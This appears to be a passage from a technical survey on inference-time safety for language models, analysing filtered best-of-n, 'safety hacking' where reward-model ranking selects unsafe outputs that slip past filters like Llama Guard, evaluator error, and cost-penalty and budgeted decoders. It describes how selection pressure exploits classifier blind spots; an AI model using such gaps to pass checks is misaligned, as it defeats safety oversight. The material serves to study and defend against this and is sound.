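Adding up these weights for all candidates with some property gives an unbiased estimate of how often the winner among n candidates has that property, for any n up to M. If several candidates have the same score, each should get the average weight of the tied group. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which applies the estimator to image generation, points out that this is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

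A filter needs only a small change. The operator places the rejected candidates below all the accepted ones, where they still count as draws but lose to any accepted candidate. The system abstains if a subset contains only rejected candidates. With r rejected candidates in the pool, this happens with probability

$$\binom{r}{n} \Big/ \binom{M}{n}$$

For example, a filter might reject two candidates from a pool of ten. Of the eight it accepts, only the one with the second-highest score is unsafe.

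| n | Abstains | Unsafe share of answers, highest score | Unsafe share of answers, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 23.3% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

The fall at the bottom of the table is weak evidence about the system. When n equals the pool size, there is only one subset, so the estimate for the prompt depends entirely on this pool's top-ranked candidate. A different pool of ten might have had an unsafe candidate at the top. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, and so does drawing a pool several times larger than the deployed n.

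### The experiments with Llama Guard

Wachi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 714 prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections of harmful requests. They kept another 179 prompts for calibration. They used the system described earlier, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, Llama Guard 3 as the filter and Beaver as the score. Each pool held 256 responses of at most 512 tokens, sampled at temperature 1.0.

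They labeled safety with a third model, the HarmBench classifier. An output counted as safety hacking if Llama Guard accepted it, the system returned it, and the HarmBench classifier labeled it unsafe. They estimated the rate for each n by shuffling every pool 100 times and taking the first n responses each time, which approximates the average over subsets.

Safety hacking rose from 9.1% of answers with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. Wachi and colleagues then replaced the Beaver reward model with Skywork-Reward-V2, keeping the same responses, filter decisions and safety labels. With Skywork, the rate fell from 9.1% to 6.8% over the same increase in candidates.

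They also split the rate of unsafe outputs into cases where the filter accepted no safe candidate and cases where it accepted at least one but an unsafe candidate scored higher.

| At n = 256, share of answers | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| No safe candidate was available | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (parts differ slightly because of rounding) | 13.4% | 6.8% |

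The top row is the same for both reward models because it depends only on the pool and the filter. The difference of 6.6 percentage points therefore comes entirely from how the two models ranked the same accepted responses. This is the strongest result of the experiment. The researchers also plotted the share of safe and unsafe accepted responses that scored above each threshold. The unsafe responses had the heavier upper tail with Beaver, and the safe ones did with Skywork, as the theory would suggest.

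Beaver's own scores went up as n grew, but gpt-5-mini's ratings went down. A response got a rating of 1 from gpt-5-mini if it was safe and fully met a legitimate request, and 0 if it was unsafe or useless.

These rates were measured on a fairly small base model from 2024, using requests from people who want harmful content. They don't measure how often an ordinary user would receive an unsafe answer. A favourable result up to n = 256 doesn't guarantee one at larger n, as Wachi and colleagues note about Skywork.

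### The split needs a random baseline

With one candidate, no unsafe response can outscore a safe one, so the entire initial 9.1% falls in the "no safe candidate" part. As n grows, most pools contain both safe and unsafe responses, so the rate shifts to the part where an unsafe response outscores a safe one, even if the ranking has no effect.

If 10% of the accepted candidates for a prompt are unsafe, choosing one at random gives an unsafe result 10% of the time at every n. At n = 1, all of these unsafe results occur because no safe candidate was available, while at n = 256, almost all occur because the system chose an unsafe candidate over safe ones. With Skywork, the rate of choosing an unsafe candidate when a safe one was available rose from zero to 5.3%, while the total unsafe rate fell.

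Wachi and colleagues attribute the rise in safety hacking to competition between safe and unsafe candidates, because the part of the rate from cases with both kinds of candidate grew, while the part from cases with no safe candidate shrank. That growth alone doesn't support their explanation. Two other results are better evidence for it: the rate with Beaver increasingly exceeded the rate for a random accepted response, and Skywork reversed the trend. Separating the two kinds of case still helps an operator decide what to fix. If most unsafe outputs appear when no safe candidate is available, a better score can't prevent them, and the operator needs a better filter or base model.

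Both parts can be computed from one pool without shuffling. If the pool has M candidates, of which a are safe and accepted and r are rejected, the probability that a subset contains an unsafe accepted candidate but no safe one is

$$\left[\binom{M-a}{n} - \binom{r}{n}\right] \Big/ \binom{M}{n}$$

Subtracting this from the total probability of an unsafe output gives the competitive part. Dividing both by the probability of an answer turns them into shares of answers.

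The baseline must use the same n as the system. A comparison with n = 1 can mislead when prompts differ, because the share of unsafe answers can rise with n even if the system chooses at random among the accepted candidates. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, and the filter accepts every candidate for them, 2% of which are unsafe. For the other half, the filter accepts only 10% of candidates, and 30% of those accepted are unsafe. With one candidate per prompt, most answers are to easy prompts, and 4.5% of all answers are unsafe. With many candidates, the system answers every prompt, and 16% of its answers are unsafe. Stroebl and colleagues found the same kind of shift toward hard tasks when they tested programs.

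### Rates per answer and rates per prompt

Wachi and colleagues repeated the Beaver experiment with ShieldGemma-2B as the filter. They set its threshold on the calibration prompts so that it accepted about as many responses as Llama Guard (82.4% against 83.0%). Without this step, a stricter filter could have looked better simply because it rejected more.

| ShieldGemma and Beaver | n = 1 | n = 256 |
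|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, share of answers | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstentions, share of prompts | 14.2% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe, share of prompts | 10.4% | 14.6% |

The last row is the product of the unsafe rate and the share of prompts that received an answer, assuming the first row counts all answers together. The unsafe rate rose by 2.7 percentage points when measured per answer and by 4.2 points when measured per prompt. The per-prompt increase is larger because the system with one candidate abstained on 14% of prompts, which avoids the harm of an unsafe answer. With 256 candidates it answered nearly every prompt, and some of the additional answers were unsafe.

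An operator needs both figures. The rate per answer isolates the effect of ranking, but reporting only this rate understates how much raising n affects users.

The published percentages imply that 705 of the 714 prompts received an answer at n = 256, and that 104 of those answers were unsafe. The filter accepted both safe and unsafe responses for 277 prompts, and an unsafe one ranked first for 97 of them. For the other seven unsafe answers, the filter had accepted no safe response.

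This run is weaker evidence for amplification than the one with Llama Guard. The standard error was about 1.0 point for the 12.1% estimate and 1.3 points for the 14.8% estimate. If the two estimates were independent, the rise of 2.7 points would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Both estimates use the same prompts, so the uncertainty of the difference is probably smaller, but the table doesn't include it. Wachi and colleagues reasonably treat the run as a check on the main experiment.

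Shuffling the pools can't reduce the uncertainty at n = 256, because each pool holds exactly 256 responses and every shuffle gives the same winner. The reported standard error of 1.3 points is what one would expect from 705 separate yes-or-no outcomes.

### The safety label comes from another classifier

The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. Wachi and colleagues measured how often the system returned a response that one classifier accepted and another labeled unsafe. They say they do not treat the HarmBench label as ground truth, but its error rate still deserves attention.

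*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) compared the HarmBench classifier with human labels on HarmBench's own validation set, which should suit the classifier well, and found that they agreed on 82.5% of the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four safety classifiers, including HarmBench's and Llama Guard 3, against 6,642 human labels and found far worse results. Guessing would be right half the time on a balanced set of harmful and harmless outputs. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

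The classifiers are more accurate in general than those figures suggest. To save labelling effort, the researchers showed people only outputs that another classifier had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the clear refusals that any classifier gets right. But filtered best-of-n also selects an unusual set of outputs, so an evaluator's accuracy on a typical sample is a poor guide to its accuracy on that set.

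As with the toxicity classifiers, false alarms make up a larger share of the evaluator's flags when harmful text is rare, and the filter makes it rare. If 200 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, and the filter rejects 95% of the unsafe ones and accepts all the safe ones, 810 responses remain, 10 of them unsafe. An evaluator that recognises 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would then flag 9 unsafe and 40 safe responses, so 40 of the 49 apparent false acceptances would be the evaluator's errors. This assumes that the filter and the evaluator err independently. If they tend to miss the same unsafe responses, the evaluator would also miss many of the real false acceptances.

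False alarms alone don't invalidate a comparison. Write s for the share of unsafe outputs that the evaluator flags, f for the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags, and θ for the true unsafe rate. The measured rate is

$$p = f + (s - f)\,\theta$$

If s and f stay the same as n grows, a rise in p means a rise in θ, and the true change is larger than the measured one. With s = 90% and f = 5%, measured rates of 9.1% and 13.4% would correspond to true rates of 4.8% and 9.9%.

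But selection may change f. Beaver gives higher scores to detailed answers that seem to comply, and the HarmBench classifier may be more likely to flag a harmless answer if it looks like compliance. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses picked at random but 9.5% of the safe responses that Beaver ranks highest, the measured rate would rise from 9.1% to 13.4% while the true rate stayed at 4.8%. Beaver could also favour harmful responses that the classifier misses, in which case the true rate would rise more than the measured one. No human labels from this experiment show whether either of these happened.

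*A Coin Flip for Safety* found a related effect in attacks that sample many outputs and keep the one that a safety classifier rates most harmful. This selection favors outputs that the classifier wrongly rates as harmful. In one case, the attack that looked most successful became the least successful after correction for these false alarms. Wachi and colleagues did not use the HarmBench classifier to select outputs, so their experiment would show this effect only to the extent that Beaver's scores correlate with the classifier's errors.

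Adding a second evaluator shows how much the result depends on the choice of evaluator. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 14% of responses, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Their agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) found agreement below 0.20 for most pairs among four other harm classifiers, including HarmBench's. A rise with n that appears under several evaluators is less likely to be a quirk of one. Agreement still doesn't prove that the rise is real, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found kinds of request on which its four classifiers were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

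### What human labels add

The most important comparison, at the deployed n, needs human labels for only the winner and one random accepted candidate per prompt. That is at most 1,428 labels for the 714 test prompts, which a small team can finish in a few days. Labeling all 182,784 responses in the test pools would take people too long. With human labels, the main result doesn't depend on the classifier. The annotators shouldn't know which outputs the ranking selected.

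If even that is too much, people can check a random sample and use it to correct the classifier's rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the average gap between classifier and human labels from that rate. For instance, a classifier might flag 13.4% of 714 winners, including 27 of the 200 that people read. If the readers find 16 false alarms and 4 unsafe outputs that the classifier missed, the true count in the sample is 15. The gap is 12 out of 200, or 6 points, so the corrected rate is 7.4%.

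The estimate that uses the classifier has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 12%. The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 7.5%, with a narrower interval of about 4% to 11%. The classifier made the estimate less precise because it was wrong more often than outputs were unsafe. When failures are rare, an operator may do better to spend the budget on having people read more of the top-ranked outputs. A classifier with few errors would help, and refined versions of the method give less weight to a poor one.

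Another correction solves the equation above for θ:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

The operator estimates s and f from outputs that people have labelled. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give confidence intervals for this estimate that account for the uncertainty in s and f. They show that the estimate remains valid when the share of errors differs between the labelled and tested outputs, as long as s and f are the same in both. With a mediocre judge, they needed about 200 labelled examples to get an interval narrower than 10 points. Detecting a change of 4 points would require many more.

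Selection may violate the condition that s and f stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on biology questions and used the same correction for both, although the judge was much better at grading one model's answers. The corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The evaluator's accuracy could also differ between random accepted candidates and winners, so an operator should measure its errors separately in each group.

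Human labels contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a classifier calibrated on them inherits these errors, because its measured accuracy is its agreement with the annotators. Labels also depend on the labelling rule. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. An operator who cares about real danger would use a different rule. For the question about paracetamol, the labels should come from someone who knows the maximum dose and checks the answer against it.

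### How many outputs to test

A filter can pass a sizable test and still accept enough unsafe candidates to cause serious harm under selection. Suppose an operator labels 600 accepted candidates and finds none unsafe. If the contamination were κ, the probability of this result would be (1 − κ)^600, which is about 5% when κ is 0.5%. The operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the contamination is at most about 0.5%.

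This may be good enough for a system that returns a random accepted candidate. But in the worst case for ranking, every unsafe candidate outscores every safe one, so the highest-scoring of 256 accepted candidates would be unsafe with probability 1 − 0.995^256, or 72%. The next table shows how many clean results are needed to lower this probability.

| Accepted candidates labelled, none unsafe | Contamination at most (95% confidence) | Best of 256 accepted, worst case |
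|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 5% |
| 76,000 | 0.004% | 1% |

Few teams could have people label 76,000 candidates, and a classifier with a false-alarm rate of even one in 1,000 would wrongly flag dozens of them.

Testing the winners takes much less human review. If the operator runs the complete system on 300 prompts and finds no unsafe winner, the rate of unsafe outputs is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Generating 256 candidates for each prompt produces 76,800 candidates, about as many as in the last row of the table, but people read only 300 of them. Ranking by the score moves the unsafe candidates it overrates toward the top, so people don't have to search for them. This test also uses the system's actual ranking instead of assuming the worst case.

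The 1% is an average over prompts like those tested, so a few prompts could still produce an unsafe answer every time. Operators should therefore test important groups of prompts separately, with 300 clean results for each group that needs its own 1% bound. If one of the 300 winners is unsafe, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

### Testing at the deployed n

A test at a smaller n can show the wrong direction for the effect as well as the wrong size. In the toy problem, ranking two accepted candidates made the system safer, but ranking thousands made nearly every answer unsafe.

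Rare candidates cause much of this difficulty. If the base model writes an unsafe answer once in 5,000 attempts, that answer would appear for about one prompt in 300 with a pool of 16 candidates, and for about one in 20 with a pool of 256. If it also scores very highly, it will hardly affect a test at n = 16 but will make up a noticeable share of the outputs at n = 256.

The tested system must also match the deployed one in sampling temperature, filter threshold and base model version. A higher temperature produces more unusual candidates, a lower threshold accepts more of them, and a new base model changes the whole pool. After any of these changes, the stored labels no longer represent the deployed system's outputs. Changing only the score takes less work to retest because the pools remain valid, though people will have to label the newly selected candidates.

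### Keeping the evaluator independent

An evaluator loses its value if the system has selected outputs that score well on it. The simplest mistake is to judge the winner by the same score used to choose it. If 100 candidates are equally good and a judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will average 2.5 above the true value. Shah and Li propose scoring each candidate several times, choosing the winner with all but one of the scores and evaluating it with the remaining one. They repeat this with each score left out in turn and average the results. If the scores are independent, this gives an unbiased estimate of the average score the judge would give the winner.

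The held-out score doesn't show whether the judge's ratings are correct, because a judge that consistently overrates confident answers will overrate them there too. Shah and Li acknowledge that their method doesn't correct this kind of disagreement between the judge and people.

*WebGPT* evaluated winners with a separate reward model, trained on a different part of the data. This model's ratings predicted human preferences well for n up to 64, but the researchers still expected it to overestimate quality at large enough n, because two models trained on similar data share some of their errors. An evaluator from another developer, with different training data and a different definition of harm, is probably safer, but the result then depends partly on that definition, as the agreement figures above show.

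Tuning reduces independence more gradually. A team might try 20 combinations of threshold, score and n, each on its own 300 prompts, and keep the one with the fewest unsafe outputs. If the true rate is 5% for all 20, the chosen combination will show a rate of just under 3% on average. Testing it again on fresh prompts corrects this underestimate, because the luck doesn't carry over.

Fresh prompts don't help if the combination was chosen because it produces outputs that the evaluator misjudges, since the same evaluator will misjudge such outputs again. In the extreme case, a team adds the evaluator to the system as a second filter. The measured rate of unsafe outputs then drops to zero because the system never returns anything that the evaluator flags. The real rate may have fallen too, but this evaluator can no longer measure it.

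A good evaluator might still be more useful inside the system than outside it. A team may reasonably put it there, but then needs a different evaluator for testing. In practice, the team can use a classifier freely during development and reserve a set of prompts and human annotators for the final decision. If the system fails that test and the team changes it in response, the next test needs new prompts.

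## Choosing and strengthening the safety constraint

If a system returns too many unsafe outputs, its operator can change the constraint, the score or the strength of selection. The constraint can be a filter on finished outputs, but a decoder can also subtract a safety cost from the score, track the cost during generation, or stay close to a model the operator trusts.

| Constraint | Guarantee | What the guarantee is about |
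|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | Every returned output passes the threshold | The filter's rating of that output |
| Penalty on the score | The average cost stays within a budget, if the penalty is well calibrated | The cost model's estimates, averaged over prompts |
| Running safety budget | Every output stays within its budget, if the search is ideal | The cost model's estimate for that output |
| Limit on divergence | The system stays close to a reference model | The reference model's probabilities |

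None of these guarantees covers true safety, so each protects users only to the extent that the learned model or the reference model is accurate on the outputs the system selects.

### Stricter thresholds

A filter gives each output a rating between 0 and 1, which should be 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one. With a threshold b, a false acceptance requires an error of at least b, and a false rejection requires an error of more than 1 − b. If ε is the filter's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs, Wachi and colleagues show that

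$$P(\text{false acceptance}) \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{b^2}, \qquad P(\text{false rejection}) \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{(1-b)^2}$$

For a filter with an ε of 0.05, the limits are as follows, as shares of everything the base model writes.

| Threshold | False acceptances at most | False rejections at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.39% | 6.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.28% | 100% |

These are worst cases, and a real filter may do much better. They show that raising the threshold soon stops lowering the guaranteed limit on false acceptances. The limit never falls below ε², here 0.25%, because the filter might give an unsafe output a rating of 1, which passes any threshold. Contamination, the unsafe share of accepted outputs, can even rise, because a stricter threshold may reject mostly safe outputs.

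The same threshold can produce different acceptance rates with different filters. ShieldGemma needed a threshold of about 0.82 to match Llama Guard's acceptance rate at 0.95.

With many candidates, false rejections do little harm on most prompts. A filter that accepts only 20% of outputs still leaves about 51 of 256 candidates. False rejections do more harm on prompts where the filter already accepts few outputs. If a stricter threshold lowers the acceptance rate on such a prompt from 1% to 0.1%, the probability of abstaining with 256 candidates rises from 8% to 77%.

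Whether a stricter threshold makes the returned outputs safer depends on which unsafe outputs it removes. For example, of every 1,000 outputs a filter accepts, 980 might be safe, 18 unsafe but vague, and 2 unsafe and fluent. If the vague ones score below every safe output and the fluent ones score above, the highest-scoring of 100 accepted candidates is unsafe 18% of the time.

A stricter threshold might reject all the vague outputs and a tenth of the safe ones. Contamination falls from 2% to 0.23%, but the system still returns an unsafe output from the same 100 candidates 18% of the time, because the vague outputs were never selected. If the operator draws more candidates to replace the rejected ones, the rate rises to 20%. A different filter might reject only the two fluent outputs. Contamination then falls only to 1.8%, but the system almost never returns an unsafe output.

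False rejections can cause similar problems among the highest-scoring outputs. If half of these outputs are unsafe, and a stricter threshold removes 80% of the safe ones but only 50% of the unsafe ones, the unsafe share rises to 71%. This could happen with the question about paracetamol if the filter became more likely to reject any answer that mentions a dose.

An operator can compare thresholds on the stored test pools, as long as the safety labels cover every output that the loosest threshold accepts. The chosen threshold then needs a final test on fresh prompts.

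### How accurate current filters are

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests of two open-weight classifiers that read a written policy and reason about whether a text violates it. In the first test, the model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right about all of them. The other two tests used public datasets and were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags.

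| Model | Right about every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The first column may make performance look worse than it is. If errors are independent across the ten policies, a model that is right about each one 92.6% of the time would be right about all ten only 46% of the time.

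Filters with the same F1 can have very different rates of false acceptance. A filter with an F1 of 80% might miss 20% of harmful texts, with 80% of its flags correct, but it might also miss 5% with 69% correct, or 30% with 93% correct. An operator of filtered best-of-n would much prefer the filter that misses 5%. A ToxicChat score is also weak evidence of how well a filter judges answers that a reward model has ranked first, because the dataset consists of questions that users put to a chatbot.

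If a classifier takes a written policy as input, an operator can change the rule without retraining, for instance by adding a paragraph about maximum doses. But OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and suggests them for more complex risks. Reasoning through the policy also takes time, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal model should assess.

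In filtered best-of-n, a slow classifier doesn't have to check every candidate. The system can rank the candidates first, then check them from the top until one passes. This returns the same output as filtering them all before ranking, because both methods select the highest-ranked candidate that the filter accepts. If 83% of the top-ranked candidates pass, the system needs about 1.2 checks per prompt on average.

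The saving makes it practical to run a slow second filter after a fast first one. If 1% of the candidates that pass the first filter are unsafe and the second catches 90% of those, the worst-case probability that the highest-scoring of 100 accepted candidates is unsafe falls from 63% to about 10%. If the filters miss many of the same unsafe candidates and the second catches only half, the probability falls only to 39%.

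### Subtracting a cost from the score

A penalty replaces the filter's yes-or-no decision with a trade-off between score and estimated harm. A cost model estimates how harmful each output is, and the system ranks outputs by r − λc, where r is the score, c is the cost, and λ is the number of points subtracted per unit of cost. Operators have often set λ by hand. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called LARA that derives λ from a budget instead.

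They start from the problem of finding the output distribution π with the highest average score, minus a charge for moving away from the base model π₀, while keeping the average cost within a budget τ:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau$$

Searching over all distributions of text is impossible. But if some distribution has an average cost strictly below τ, the problem has the same solution as a search over the single number λ ≥ 0, called the dual problem. It minimizes

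$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right] + \lambda\tau$$

For each λ, the best distribution multiplies the base model's probability of an output by a factor proportional to e^((r − λc)/β). The slope of g is τ minus the average cost under that distribution, so a negative slope means that the average cost exceeds the budget τ and λ must rise. Because the slope never decreases as λ grows, binary search can find where it reaches zero. The algorithm tests the midpoint of an interval, keeps the half that contains the zero, and repeats. Narrowing the interval from a width of 20 to 0.001 takes 15 steps.

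Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. As a precaution, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20. Lower costs are safer, and zero has no special meaning here.

| Budget for average cost | λ | Average cost of the returned outputs |
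|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | |

The penalty λ rises steeply at the tightest budgets. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies λ by ten, and the score then hardly affects the choice of output. No penalty can meet a budget of −5, because the base model doesn't write enough outputs with such a low cost.

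Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated λ as exact for best-of-n, but their theorem covers the reweighted distribution, which differs from the one best-of-n produces. Multiplying r, c and τ by ten would leave every best-of-n winner unchanged, yet it would generally change the calibrated λ. The measured costs in the table are therefore better evidence that the budget holds than the theorem is.

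An operator can also choose λ more directly, by running the binary search on the average cost of the best-of-n winners, using stored pools and the deployed n. This works because raising λ never increases the winner's cost in a fixed pool. If output A wins at one λ and B wins at a higher one, adding the two inequalities that make them winners shows that B's cost is no higher than A's.

### Two evaluators that disagree

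Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They first fine-tuned both models to follow instructions, then trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They set the cost budget at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, with a lower budget for Llama because its fine-tuned model already had a low average cost. Since the budgets were chosen to suit each model, meeting them is weak evidence of absolute safety. The calibrated λ was 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. Smaller values exceeded the budget, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

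In the final comparison on Llama, two public Beaver models rated responses to 1,024 test prompts for helpfulness and harm. By these ratings, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that don't change the model's weights. It was also more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the model against separate reward and cost models, did best overall. Best-of-20 without a penalty returned very harmful responses.

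GPT-4o-mini also rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and changing λ barely changed its ratings of best-of-20. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two into one impression of quality, because its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73 across all methods and settings, against 0.13 for the Beaver models. They recommend the Beaver models for checking the budget.

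That explanation is plausible, but the correlations don't rule out shared errors between the Beaver evaluators and the cost model used for selection. The evaluators come from the research group behind BeaverTails, the dataset used to train the cost model. Shared errors could lead the evaluators to score the winners as much safer than they are. Human labels for a few hundred winners at λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 would help decide between the two explanations.

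### Selection favors underestimated costs

A penalty favors outputs with a low measured cost, but that cost can be low because the output is safe or because the cost model underestimates its harm. Suppose the score r, the true cost and the cost model's error are independent standard normal variables, and λ = 1. The system then ranks outputs by the score minus the true cost minus the error, which has a variance of 3. The highest of 100 such values averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 4.34. The three parts contribute equally, so the selected output has an average true cost of −1.45 and an average error of −1.45, which gives an average measured cost of −2.90.

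| λ | Score of the winner | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | −2.05 | −1.02 |
| 1 | 1.45 | −2.90 | −1.45 |
| 2 | 0.84 | −3.34 | −1.67 |

An operator with a budget of −2 would conclude that λ = 0.5 is enough, but the true cost at that setting is −1.02, which is over budget. No λ is enough, because even when the system ignores the score and picks the candidate with the lowest measured cost out of 100, the true cost averages −1.77.

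This is regressional Goodhart applied to the cost, so the errors shrink the benefit without reversing it. Better calibration of λ doesn't help, because the calibration uses the measured cost. The operator has to compare measured and judged costs on the selected outputs, because underestimates are concentrated there.

### Why a limit on average cost is weak

A system can meet a budget on average cost and still produce a few terrible outputs if most of its outputs are harmless. For example, if 95% of its responses have a cost of −5 and the other 5% have a cost of +15, the average is −4, which meets the budget for Llama. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the expected cost can miss rare but severe failures, and point to training methods that constrain more of the cost distribution.

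A penalty also lets a high score outweigh the safety signal. At λ = 0.6, an output whose cost is 5 units higher than its rival's still wins if its score is more than 3 points higher. A hard filter rejects any output that fails it, whatever the score. A system can use both, with a filter to reject clear violations and a penalty to lower the rank of doubtful outputs that pass. This would suit a system that ranks with Beaver, which Dai and colleagues paired with a cost model. Wachi and colleagues did not include such a penalty in their experiments.

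### Judging text before it is finished

Some decoders apply the safety signal at every token. They compute the signal for the text so far with each possible next token appended, add a multiple of it to that token's log-probability, then sample. This can steer the model away from a harmful answer early, without generating many complete candidates. But the signal has to be computed before the answer is complete. "You can take two tablets with your cold remedy" is dangerous advice if the answer stops there, but may be fine if it continues "as long as the remedy contains no paracetamol".

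Chittepu and colleagues compared three such decoders, which differ in how they score unfinished text:

- ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete responses, which has never seen fragments.
- PARGS trains on fragments but gives each the label of the response it came from, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer counts as harmful.
- Controlled decoding trains a model to predict the average final reward if the base model continues from the fragment.

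The Beaver models rated all three decoders less helpful but more harmless than the fine-tuned model they started from, and rated controlled decoding the most harmless. GPT-4o-mini rated controlled decoding the best of the three. Chittepu and colleagues attribute its lead to its training target, which is the most appropriate for a fragment. The results fit that explanation, but the decoders also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training target. Best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than all three.

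A prediction of the average outcome assumes that the base model will write the rest of the answer, but the decoder keeps steering it. Small errors also accumulate. If the scorer raises the odds of one kind of bad answer by 5% at each of 200 tokens, it raises them about 17,000-fold overall, whereas best-of-n with 256 candidates can't make any output more than 256 times as likely.

### An "almost sure" guarantee about a learned cost

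*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee that covers every response. Its method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget and subtracts each token's harm score as the model writes. A response that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty. The paper's theorem states that if the best strategy for this problem has a finite expected penalty, that strategy stays within the budget almost surely (with probability one).

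If the strategy exceeded the budget with any positive probability, its expected penalty would be infinite. The guarantee therefore follows almost directly from the infinite penalty, and its practical value depends on the assumptions.

The theorem's guarantee protects against harm only if the cost function measures harm correctly. The theorem holds for any cost function that meets its technical conditions, including a learned model that gives dangerous answers a cost of zero. Costs must also never be negative, so an operator would have to clip or rescale the estimates from a cost model like Chittepu and colleagues', which are often negative. Finally, some strategy must be able to finish a response within the budget.

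The theorem also applies only to the ideal strategy, which no system can compute. In practice, InferenceGuard uses a form of beam search, in some cases with a small network that predicts whether the response will stay within the budget, and replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. On Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget, so about 9% broke the limit that the ideal strategy would almost surely keep. On Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, 100% stayed within it.

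The same learned cost model defined the budget and produced these safety rates, so the rates show how well the search satisfied that model. An unsafe response that the model mistakenly scored as safe counted as safe. An independent evaluator could have found more or fewer unsafe responses.

Ji and colleagues found that decoders with an r − λc penalty could have a reasonable average cost while many individual responses exceeded the budget. They also found that ARGS often stayed within the budget by writing very short answers. A sum of non-negative costs never falls as a text gets longer, so an empty answer always passes. Researchers using exact search had already found the same weakness in translation models.

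### Staying close to a model trained on trusted data

A safety constraint does not need a classifier if the operator has a model that is unlikely to produce the unwanted text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to prevent language models from copying copyrighted books. The safe model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The risky model is more capable but may have memorized copyrighted passages.

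At each token, the decoder chooses the distribution closest to the risky model's among those whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within an allowance. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions. For example, if there are only two possible next words, the risky model might give the one that continues a memorized sentence a probability of 99%, while the safe model gives it 1%. Weighting the two distributions equally gives each word 50% and uses 1.6 nats of the allowance.

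The divergences at successive tokens add up, so the allowances together set a limit K for the whole text. The decoder carries any unused allowance over to later tokens. It also starts with a smaller allowance if the risky model assigns parts of the prompt a far higher probability than the safe model does, which suggests that the risky model has memorized the source.

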